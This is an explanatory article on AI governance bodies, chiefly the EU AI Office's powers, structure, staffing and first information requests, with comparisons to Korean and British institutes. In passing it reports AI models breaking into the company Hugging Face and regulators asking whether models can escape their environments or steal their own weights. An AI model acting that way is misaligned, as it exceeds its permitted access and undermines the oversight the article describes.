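# Interdisciplinary digital governance units: the EU AI Office, Korea's AI Safety Institute and similar bodies

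## What these units are and the two bodies they are modelled on

An interdisciplinary digital governance unit ("governance unit") is a public body or department in which legal, technical and policy staff work together to oversee artificial intelligence (AI) or other digital technology. Governments have set up a number of them since 2023, mostly to deal with AI. Two bodies commonly serve as templates that others copy or are advised to copy: the European Union's AI Office, which enforces a law, and South Korea's AI Safety Institute, which does research and testing and has no regulatory role. Germany, Poland, Malta and Malaysia have newer bodies. No common law or standard lays down what a governance unit must look like, so how much each country took from either template has to be assessed separately.

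### Why lawyers, engineers and policy officials work together

One decision that officials have to make under the EU's AI Act is whether a general-purpose AI model poses a "systemic risk". A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and other firms can build it into their products. Systemic risk is the Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable of these models could cause. Developers of models with systemic risk have stricter duties on testing, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity.

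Answering this legal question requires a technical test. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), Article 51 of the Act depends on whether the model has "high-impact capabilities", which officials assess with benchmarks and other technical tools. The Act presumes such capabilities once training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations by multiplying the model's parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) by the tokens (word fragments) in its training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it comes to 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the presumption applies. Somebody in the office has to be able to make that estimate, possibly from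 figures that the developer has not published.

Someone else has to defend the classification, because Article 52 lets a developer contest it. In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) expected developers below the threshold to use that route, perhaps as far as the EU's Court of Justice. They also warned that rich companies could litigate to delay the stricter duties. A borderline model then requires a policy choice. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can classify the model on its own initiative, leave it alone, or change the threshold, which Novelli and colleagues already thought was quickly becoming outdated as smaller models grew more capable. Three separate departments could pass the case between them, but the lawyer needs to know what a benchmark can prove before relying on it, and the engineer needs to know which legal criterion the benchmark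 has to meet.

Another reason to employ engineers in particular is that most of the expertise needed to govern advanced AI is held by the companies that regulators oversee, as von Knebel points out in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*. A company can overwhelm officials with complex material or show them only a selection. Stix (2021) made a similar argument about testing equipment in *Foundations for the Future*: an institution that cannot check a technical claim gives influence to whoever supplies it. Outside experts help only if staff know what to ask them. In Stix's view, "any single one background is insufficient for the task at hand". Neither paper compares mixed teams with single-profession ones, so the case for governance units still rests on arguments like these rather than on measured results.

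### A regulator and a research institute

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission's Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CNECT), which works much like a national digital ministry. The Office's mandate is mainly to apply the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, and it can investigate the companies that develop them. It prepares binding decisions, which the Commission then makes. The Office also carries out model evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold.

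South Korea's AI Safety Institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a public laboratory. Like other AI safety institutes, it is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks, and like most of them it has no power to regulate. Article 12 of the country's AI law covers it. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the US think tank ITIF, recommends amending that article so that the institute can test systems already in use in high-impact sectors and publish its findings. ("High-impact" is the Korean law's term for uses that can seriously affect safety or rights, such as hiring, loans and medicine.) The amendment would widen what the institute examines but would not give it the power to fine anyone.

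A country that wants to copy both bodies therefore has to choose between two kinds of mandate or combine them. The argument for keeping them separate is that a company may well show an unreleased model more readily to a scientist than to an enforcer. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that German interest groups wanted their country's new institute to be clearly distinct from the regulators so that AI developers would cooperate with it on the basis of trust.

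A unit with a purely scientific role can do little about a bad result. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced AI. Eleven had an evaluation body, but only the EU AI Office could act on what it found. Britain's institute, for instance, tests the models that companies choose to submit and cannot require changes to them. Of the 31 bodies in the sample that governments had created or proposed specifically for AI, four had enforcement powers, including one that existed only in a Kenyan bill. The sample leaves out the United States and China, as well as defence and national security rules, so these figures describe civilian oversight in countries that mostly import their AI.

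Combining the two mandates is possible, and the EU has partly done so. Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Ahead*, found that the AI Office and the UK institute have overlapping mandates and share various functions. Combining them is easier for a regulator, which can hire people to run tests, than for a research institute, which needs a new law before it can compel anybody.

### How the two types arose

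Britain set up the first AI safety institute. Its government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, when it hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley. The institute is now called the AI Security Institute. The United States announced its own institute, also in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, grouped these three as technical government bodies with a clear focus on the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The British institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff. Some critics thought the new institutes too specialised, or feared that they would duplicate existing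 standards bodies. Others worried that working closely with industry might affect their impartiality.

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) created the AI Office before the AI Act had become law. Negotiators had reached a political agreement on the Act the previous December, and the Commission wanted preparations to begin at once. Araujo and colleagues treated the Office as a contemporary of the first AI safety institutes but a distinct kind of body, with a much broader and stronger mandate. They also noted that it does much of the work of an institute, has its own AI safety unit and takes part in the institutes' international meetings.

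In May 2024, governments meeting in Seoul adopted a Statement of Intent in which they agreed to support the development of safety institutes and build networks between them. The statement, as Pralle and colleagues quote it, gives the institutes the modest role of safety research, testing, or guidance for AI systems on the market or in public use, with no enforcement. Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions, not yet including Korea, that had an institute or a similar body by October 2024.

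Some later founders have drawn on bodies other than the EU's and Korea's. Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an institute, and Pralle and colleagues name the British institute as an inspiration for it.

### A loose term, and what people recommend

The phrase "interdisciplinary digital governance unit" has no settled definition, and policy proposals in this field use other names. Clarke's *Digital Government Units* uses a similar phrase for central government teams that, from 2011 onwards, set out to fix costly and underperforming online public services. Those teams build services and do not oversee technology companies.

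The AI Act comes closest to describing such units in law. Novelli and colleagues report that Article 70(3) requires the national authorities that apply the Act to have enough permanently available staff, with expertise ranging from data computing to fundamental rights. The Act sets no equivalent requirement for the AI Office.

The European Parliament asked for something close to a governance unit well before the Act. Stix cites a 2017 resolution and a 2019 report, both calling for a European AI agency to supply technical, legal and ethical expertise. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act did not include one. Novelli and colleagues, writing after the Act had taken shape, recommended that member states consider a "competence center" inside an existing authority, such as a banking or network regulator, where lawyers and computer scientists would form teams for particular cases. Germany's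 digital industry association, Bitkom (2026), wants a company owned by the federal government. Von Knebel's first recommendation is higher pay for specialists and research budgets that let regulators commission their own technical assessments. His other five recommendations deal mostly with how regulators can learn from outsiders without falling under industry's influence.

The most recent proposal, which is also wider, came in September 2026, when more than 30 countries, led by Finland and Norway, called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models before release and suggested exploring a new international institution. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supported the testing but preferred a network of many expert institutions able to challenge both governments and companies. Nearly all of these writers want more expertise that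 does not depend on the companies, but they disagree about where to put it.

### Four choices in building a unit

Governance units differ in the institution they legally belong to, their power to compel, their mix of staff and how they combine different professions. The first of these has drawn the most debate.

*Options for an AI Governance Entity*, a draft by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, sets out arguments for and against a new agency. Such an agency gathers expertise and institutional memory in one place and can catch problems that would otherwise fall between departments. However, it takes time and money to build, may struggle to attract staff and draws work away from departments that know their sector. Novelli and colleagues also thought a new agency would take too long to set up, given the Act's deadlines. Stix disagreed, arguing that building a new institution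 might be quicker and cheaper than using up political goodwill to restructure an old one. Governments have mostly chosen existing bodies. Of the 144 that Schwab and colleagues recorded, 113 existed before they were given responsibility for AI. That is evidence of what governments find convenient, but it is weak evidence of which arrangement works better.

An office within a ministry or existing authority is cheaper and can use powers its host already has, but it inherits the host's priorities. The AI Office follows DG CNECT's annual management plan, and its founding decision gives it the task of supporting the faster development and use of trustworthy AI as well as helping to enforce the law. Novelli and colleagues also worried that outsiders would struggle to see what the Office had contributed to a Commission decision, which would make the decision harder to challenge.

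A laboratory can offer researchers and a working scientific culture from the first day. The closest of SCSP's options is a small government staff that relies on a federally funded research centre for analysis. SCSP expected such a centre to provide lasting expertise with fewer conflicts of interest than outside contractors, but doubted that it would save money and questioned whether it could attract good people for the long term. The larger problem is that a laboratory's findings change nothing until an authority with legal powers acts on them.

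Some governments and advisers have considered alternatives to these three arrangements. A state-owned company, which Bitkom favours and Pralle and colleagues discuss for Germany, could avoid public pay limits if the legislature granted an exemption. A unit at the centre of government can convene ministries on neutral ground, but SCSP noted that in the United States it could not regulate directly. France's national institute brings together four existing organisations without creating a new legal entity, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*.

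Investigators can have more or less power to compel companies. Stix distinguished an investigator that relies on public information, or on whatever a company agrees to hand over, from one with a legal right to internal documents, data and audits. A regulator usually exercises such a right through a request for information, a formal letter asking a company for documents or answers. The investigator could also have the power to impose penalties, but Stix left open the option of giving that power to a separate institution. She thought investigative powers were mostly worthwhile only where there are binding rules and an investigator can check compliance with them. This helps explain why bodies that predate their country's AI law tend to lack such powers.

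The main trade-off in staffing is between permanence and current knowledge. SCSP expected a permanent workforce to build capacity inside government and reduce conflicts of interest, but also to cost a lot and limit movement of people between government and industry. A small permanent core with rotating fellows from universities and companies costs less and keeps knowledge current. However, people with ties to industry may then review its products, and SCSP thought this would make some companies hesitate to submit their tools for fear of losing trade secrets.

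The professions can work together in a case team or through a board of regulators. In a case team, technical, legal and policy staff work on the same investigation, much as Novelli and colleagues imagined for their competence centre. They expected technical posts to be the hardest to fill. A board of regulators brings together existing authorities, each with its own specialists. How much it can do depends on its powers. The EU's AI Board, for example, has a representative from every member state but cannot make a binding decision in a dispute between national authorities.

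Secondment means lending an employee to another organisation for a fixed time. It is a quick way to get an engineer into a regulator, but the evidence on its risks is mixed. Von Knebel cites findings that commissioners who later took industry jobs became friendlier to industry in their last year in office, but also studies in which companies preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average. He suggests that governments consider making regulators wait at least two years before joining a company they used to oversee, though he notes that this may also deter good candidates.

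An outside consortium leaves much of the expertise in universities and companies and links it to the unit by agreement. This can sustain cooperation for years, but it can also leave the unit dependent on its partners' equipment or money. The balance of members also matters a good deal. Von Knebel gives the example of the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, an advisory panel that had four ethicists among its 52 members. Its guidelines won praise around the world, but the group had dropped the idea of ethical red lines for autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens.

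## The EU AI Office: mandate, structure and staff

The AI Office is a directorate within the European Commission's DG CNECT, not an independent agency. Its basis in the AI Act is Article 64, under which the Commission develops the EU's expertise in AI through the Office and member states must facilitate the Office's tasks. The Act defines the Office as a "function" of the Commission and treats every mention of the Office as a mention of the Commission, so a letter from the Office to a company is legally a letter from the Commission.

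### Independence

The Commission can largely decide how the Office is organised. Under the Act, as reprinted in Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, only the Commission may enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and it must entrust that work to the Office, but it keeps its usual freedom to organise its departments. In May 2024 it formed the Office's units by restructuring an existing AI unit, as Kroet reported in *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge*. Lucilla Sioli, the first head, had until then been the Commission's director for AI and digital industry, so the Office grew out of a department that already worked on industrial policy.

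Member states later asked whether the Office would become an agency. In answers published by the Council of the EU, the Commission said the Office's new enforcement powers did not require this, because the Commission already enforces competition law and other digital laws from within its own departments. It also explained that the Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority (the national regulator that checks whether products or AI systems on the market comply with the law) but is not legally one, so it does not have to meet the independence requirements for such authorities.

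The legal argument may well be correct, but it leaves the Office less protected from politics than the national regulators it works with. Its staff prepare decisions for commissioners who must also consider trade, industry and relations with Washington. In September 2026 Satariano and Kang of the New York Times reported that the commissioners had yet to decide whether to step up regulation, given the harm it might do to Europe if other countries did not follow. The same article, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, said that fears about competitiveness had already slowed the Act's implementation. This is evidence that commissioners are generally reluctant, but not that they have blocked a particular case.

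The arrangement also has some advantages. An order to withdraw a leading American model would have diplomatic consequences, and a decision by the whole Commission carries more weight than one by a small technical agency. Companies can also challenge any fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

### Six units and two advisers

The European Commission's web page *European AI Office* lists six units. Two do most of the enforcement of the AI Act. The Regulation and Compliance unit handles the legal work, and the AI Safety unit examines how developers of the most advanced models manage risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

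The other four units mainly support AI in research, business and public services: "Excellence in AI and Robotics", "AI Innovation and Policy Coordination", "AI for Societal Good" and "AI in Health and Life Science". The health unit was not among the five that the Commission announced in 2024. The office also has a Lead Scientific Advisor and an International Affairs Advisor. Applications for the scientific post closed in December 2024, but it was still vacant the following September. By the time enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

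The Office can also call on outside advisers. On 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, whose backgrounds include frontier AI, engineering and technical auditing (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel can alert the Office to systemic risks and ask the Commission to obtain information from a company. An Advisory Forum drawn from industry, universities, think tanks and civil society also gives advice. Members of both bodies serve for two years.

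The Office promotes the use of AI as well as investigating the companies that supply it. It advises on testing AI in real-world conditions and runs the AI Pact, through which businesses prepare for the Act and share good practice. It also supports the Apply AI Strategy, which the Commission launched in October 2025 to get more European companies, especially smaller ones, to use AI.

The official case for combining these tasks is that trust in AI helps it spread. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, has argued that good regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on. Combining them is also practical, because people who help start-ups test their products learn how companies build AI systems, and a small office can ask them for advice during an investigation. The regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out new systems under a regulator's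 supervision, needs both kinds of expertise.

However, a director whose success depends partly on AI adoption has a reason to go easy on enforcement, or at least to delay it. Enforcement and promotion also compete for posts. The compliance and safety units had 71 people in the summer of 2026, about half of the Office's total. Most of the companies with advanced models are American or Chinese, while the promotion is meant to benefit Europe, so a fined American developer could complain that the same directorate is helping its European competitors. The opposite risk arises with Mistral, the French developer, because the Office would have to be strict with a company that Europe badly wants to succeed. Keeping enforcement in separate units reduces these problems, but all six units belong to one directorate.

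### Powers over general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. During that year, the AI Office relied on "technical compliance dialogues" with developers about risk assessments and safeguards. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Office still prefers these dialogues but can use formal powers when they are not enough. It sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026.

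Four articles contain most of the formal powers. Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation that the Act already requires a developer to keep, and anything else it needs to check compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. A company can let its lawyers reply, but it remains responsible for what they send.

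Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate the model itself, after consulting the AI Board of member-state representatives. It can do so to check compliance when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The Commission can demand access through an API (an interface that lets outside software send queries to the model) or other technical means, including the source code. It can also appoint independent experts to do the testing.

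An evaluator who can inspect a model learns much more than one who can only type questions into a chatbot, so the definition of "access" matters. The Commission defined it in July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Access may include the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour), the infrastructure that hosts it, and everything that the developer's own employees can see. The Commission can set minimum speeds so that a slow connection does not spoil a test. It can also make a company switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators were doing.

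The same regulation requires the Commission to consider outside experts' independence from developers before appointing them. It must look at shared ownership, staff or resources, and at any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically rule an expert out. The developer may object to the choice, and the Commission can end the appointment if the expert's independence is in serious doubt. A complete ban on such ties might have left few people to appoint, because many of the best evaluators have worked for the companies they would be testing.

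Article 93 is about putting things right. Where it is necessary and appropriate, the Commission can request that a developer:

- comply with the general duties in Articles 53 and 54, such as keeping technical documentation;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

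The Commission can use this provision to demand new safeguards against systemic risk only after an evaluation, which makes the engineers' work legally necessary. A developer can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and close the matter.

Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the model rules, ignores a Commission request, gives misleading information or refuses access to its model. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to companies with turnover below €500 million. A company with €20 billion in turnover could pay up to €600 million, and one with €100 million could pay up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. The Act's better-known maximum of 7% applies to prohibited uses of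 AI, not to the model rules.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow it at least 21 days to reply in writing. It must also let the company see the evidence, with some protection for other firms' business secrets. These steps protect the company, but they take time and legal staff. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can act faster in urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. It can then order interim measures based on an initial finding that the company has broken the law, including keeping a model off the market while it investigates.

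These powers work best on companies that want to keep selling in Europe. They also depend on the Office's staff knowing what to ask for, which is partly why its staffing has attracted so much attention.

### What the 2026 omnibus moved to the Office

The Act distinguishes general-purpose models from AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. The Commission has always had sole responsibility for the model rules. National authorities supervise most systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers those that EU institutions use.

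The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) changed this division in July 2026. An omnibus is a law that amends several others at once. Article 75, as amended, makes the AI Office the only supervisor for two kinds of systems. The first is systems whose developer also made the underlying model. The omnibus extended this to companies in the same corporate group, so a firm cannot change its supervisor by putting its model and its chatbot in different subsidiaries. The second is systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services.

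A chatbot from a company that trains its own model now falls to the Office. If a start-up builds a recruitment tool on somebody else's model, a national authority remains responsible for the tool, while the Office supervises the model underneath. National authorities also keep some systems that would otherwise have moved to Brussels:

- systems related to products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices;
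- systems for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice;
- certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

Because one product can involve both levels, the amended article has detailed rules on cooperation. A national authority that suspects a breach by a company under the Office's supervision can ask the Office to look into it, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. If a national investigation stalls because the authority cannot get information about the underlying model, the Office must enforce access and pass on what is relevant within 30 days. National authorities, in turn, must assist the Office with inspections on their territory, and the Office must notify the national authority concerned before it takes a system off that country's market.

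The omnibus gave the Office more powers and duties. The Office can now carry out remote and on-site inspections and set up an EU-level sandbox. It receives reports of serious incidents involving the high-risk systems it supervises. It is also responsible for checking some of these systems before they go on sale, although the Commission will delegate the checks to specialised testing bodies, which the developers pay.

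The new responsibilities took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. Much of the work will come later, because the omnibus also postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. For now, the Office's supervision of systems mostly concerns prohibited practices and new transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine, so it has some time to hire.

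Centralising supervision prevents 27 authorities from reaching different conclusions about the same chatbot, but some overlap remains inside the Commission. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, so the Digital Services Act also applies to it. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface thinks the main remaining gap is institutional, and recommends that the AI Office and the Commission's Digital Services Act team connect their risk assessments.

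### The July 2026 recruitment call

The European Commission's job advertisement, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), gives the clearest description of how the Office combines professions. It invited people to express interest by 8 September in about 40 contract posts, which the Commission expects to open during 2027. Most are for the compliance and safety units. The Commission is looking for technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals.

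Technology specialists develop benchmarks, evaluate models and investigate possible breaches in "multidisciplinary case teams", sometimes jointly with member states. The Commission divides the technical profile into ten sub-profiles, and only some of them describe what most people would call an AI engineer:

- machine learning, including language models and AI agents;
- software engineering;
- AI safety, such as testing models and studying how they work internally;
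- AI security, such as protecting model weights from theft;
- AI infrastructure, meaning chips and data centres;
- particular risks, such as loss of control, cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons;
- social science, with experiments and surveys on AI's effects on society;
- audit and compliance;
- forecasting and economic analysis;
- technical project management.

Legal officers work in the same case teams and help write guidelines and secondary legislation. They need a master's degree in law with at least two years' relevant experience, or a bachelor's degree with three. The experience must include hands-on compliance work, audits or investigations in EU digital law, competition law or product safety, at an authority or on behalf of companies. They must also know the legal problems that AI raises.

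Operations specialists track the Office's dealings with each developer. They sort incoming messages, prepare briefings, and flag inconsistencies and missed deadlines. Paralegals manage the case file and do legal research and a first review of the evidence. An investigation needs a complete record because it could lead to a fine of hundreds of millions of euros and then a court case.

Suppose that a developer's risk assessment leaves out the results of its cyberattack tests. An operations specialist might notice the gap, and a technology specialist would judge whether the missing results matter. The legal officer would then draft a request under Article 91, and a paralegal would log the reply. If the reply was inadequate, the technology specialist would have to explain why in terms that could justify an evaluation under Article 92. The Commission's selection criteria reflect how much legal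 and technical staff depend on each other. It asks both to explain complex technical ideas clearly, and it counts regulatory experience or a legal background as an asset for technology specialists. There is no separate profile for policy officials, though lawyers and technology specialists both contribute to policy.

The first contract for the AI Office posts lasts one year and can be extended to a total of six. Applicants must be citizens of an EU country, know one official EU language thoroughly and have a satisfactory command of another. They must also register in the EU's recruitment database and pass a multiple-choice test before the Commission can hire them. Applicants who pass may still not get a job, because all the posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget and its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034.

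Short contracts let the Office change its mix of skills as the technology changes. However, a major case could easily outlast a specialist's first contract, and a specialist who leaves halfway through takes a good deal of knowledge about the company's systems with them. Under the six-year limit, the Office will eventually lose even contract staff who want to stay, unless they find another route into a permanent post. Conflict-of-interest rules apply to the posts, but specialists on one-year contracts still have reason to think about their next employer, which may be a company they are supervising.

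### How many people work there

Published staff figures for the Office range from 36 to more than 140. They are mostly consistent, given their different dates and the different groups of staff they cover.

In 2024 the Commission planned for a staff of 140, about 80 of whom it still had to recruit. By that December the Office had about 85, only some 30 of them working specifically on the AI Act, according to Voss, a German member of the European Parliament (MEP). *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives a total of 125 for late 2025, 15 short of the plan. The Commission's web page still listed "more than 125" after May 2026, although Virkkunen had given a higher figure earlier that year. In a parliamentary reply, she put the total at more than 140, including over 40 in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European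 Commission’s AI Office*.

The figure of 36, from The Next Web's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), covers only the unit that evaluates advanced models. Politis' figure of 71 also includes the compliance unit. The small difference between 36 and "over 40" could be due to staff departures or different ways of counting temporary and support staff.

| Date | Number | People counted | Source |
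|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 140 | Whole Office, as planned | Kroet |
| December 2024 | about 85 | Whole Office | Voss |
| Late 2025 | 125 | Whole Office | *Regulating AI Agents* |
| 2026, before August | over 140 | Whole Office | Pisonero Hernández |
| 2026, before August | over 40 | Safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| July 2026 | 36 | Safety unit | The Next Web |
| About 1 August 2026 | 71 | Compliance and safety units | Politis |
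| September 2026 | about 40 | Safety unit | Uuk |
| 2027 | about 40 | Contract posts expected | European Commission |

If the Commission fills all 40 posts and nobody leaves, the compliance and safety units will grow from 71 people to about 111. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the Office was adding 38 people, who would begin monitoring AI companies. If these are the same posts, most of the new staff will not start until 2027.

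The Commission estimated that it needed 53 extra full-time staff for its duties under the omnibus. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported the plan in November 2025. The 40 contract posts may count towards the 53, but they would not be enough, and they are also meant to strengthen enforcement of the Act as a whole.

### Calls for more staff

Voss wanted more than 200 people working on the AI Act in 2025, when the Office had about 30. On 18 May 2026 he and four other MEPs from different political groups wrote to the Commission that the Office's resources did not seem to match the scale and complexity of its tasks. Later that year eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked for an increase from 36 to 160 people by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), an article on a Czech website. AI Founders expected a team of 36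 to act selectively, on complaints, rather than inspect companies systematically.

None of these numbers comes with a published calculation of the workload, so they are better read as political demands than as estimates. The concern behind them appears in a November 2026 letter to EU leaders, in which the Future Society, a think tank, and other organisations wrote that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to verify those claims, for example on the computing power a company has used or the results of its evaluations. Repeating a company's tests takes more staff than reading its documents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the organisations also urged the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

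The Commission has answered that its capacity is growing and that the new powers will help. Replying to a parliamentary question about whether the EU could enforce its rules on advanced models, Virkkunen pointed to the technical backgrounds of the safety unit's staff and to support from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. She added that requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models would become mandatory in August. This mattered because in the months before, the Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, and more staff alone could not have solved that problem.

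In the omnibus, Parliament and the member states also required the Commission to give the Office adequate human, financial and technical resources, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). What counts as "adequate" is very much open to argument, and the recruitment call shows that the next posts still depend on the budget. In the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, Voss complained that enforcement was not at the level he would like.

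### Why hiring has been slow

Besides funding obstacles, the Office has had trouble filling existing posts. In September 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the safety unit still had no head, more than a year after the Office opened.

Pay was one reason the Office had difficulty hiring technical staff. Recent vacancies offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, with very low tax. That is a good salary in most European professions, but technical staff at leading AI companies can earn over a million dollars. The EU's rigid pay scales left the Office little room to offer more to a candidate it particularly needed. Recruitment also took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited.

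Nationality further limited whom the office could hire, because Commission staff must be EU citizens and there is informal pressure to balance posts among the 27 countries. Siddhi Pal of interface told Transformer that the pool of AI specialists with European nationality was very small. Many had moved to the United States for higher pay or preferred cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

The Office did attract some strong candidates. Its safety unit hired Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND, and Simon Möller from Google. It also recruited Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute, although at least two people moved the other way in 2025.

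The British institute grew much faster than the AI Office. By August 2025 it had around 250 people, about 90 of them technical, while the whole AI Office had a little over 125. It could pay above normal civil-service rates and hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. Its starting budget was more than twice the Office's €46.5 million. Its founders freed it from much of the usual government procedure so that it could work like what its chair, Ian Hogarth, called "great startups within government".

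The two totals are not fully comparable. The British institute does not regulate, so its researchers can concentrate on advanced models and don't have to write guidelines for a whole industry, give companies formal hearings or defend fines in court. Many scientists find such a job more appealing, which may explain part of the difference in hiring speed. The Office's total includes people who promote AI in health care or robotics and have no counterpart at the British institute. It excludes the Scientific Panel and any experts whom the Commission appoints for an evaluation.

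The Office is still short of staff when the comparison is limited to people who study advanced models. The British institute had about 90 technical staff in 2025, more than twice the number in the Office's entire safety unit a year later. The difference in mandate arguably makes the shortage worse, because a regulator needs staff to test models and more staff to turn the results into decisions that can withstand legal challenge. The Office's legal powers can make up for some of the shortage, since it can demand documents and access that the British institute has to negotiate for, but it still needs staff to examine what it obtains.

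The obstacles to hiring come from the Commission's general staff rules, which the Office accepted along with its place inside DG CNECT. The difference in mandate does not explain them either. Enforcing a law does not require low pay for engineers or several months to make a job offer, and a citizenship rule is easier to defend for officials who exercise public power than for a specialist who only runs tests. A country could give a similar body the same legal powers without adopting these hiring conditions.

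## The EU AI Office's first information requests, August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who is well placed to know it as the founder of a firm that represents model developers in the EU.

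The letters can't have gone out on 29 August, the date given in some accounts, including Nair's *EU AI Office Hiring 40 Enforcement Staff Signals Q4 Crackdown* (2026). On 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted Commissioner Virkkunen as confirming that the Commission had used its new powers that week. The 29th, a Saturday, also doesn't match the Commission's confirmation to the wider press, which came at a midday briefing on 1 September, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

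### What the Commission asked

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier described two tracks, one on the safety and security of the most advanced models and the other mainly on copyright and transparency (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

On safety, Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models, digitally and physically, from theft by people or AI. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of their models after release. In October, she added that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

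The Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU rules on copyright. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train a model, and many had published very little or nothing. According to Euractiv, the Commission wrote to developers that had not published the summary or had not answered its informal questions.

Mätzler adds that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, which sets stricter duties for them. He concludes from the letters that the Office now expects every developer to have done its preparation, which includes checking whether its model counts as general-purpose or as a systemic risk, drafting the documentation and appointing a representative. It also includes either signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments for meeting the Act's duties, or complying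 in another way.

The Commission has not named the recipients. In Euractiv's report, "more than 30" refers to the copyright questions, so it is unclear how many companies received safety questions. Nair lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients, but Cornelißen noted in mid-September that the Commission had not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a formal request. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them, and Regnier said the letters went mainly to companies without such informal contact.

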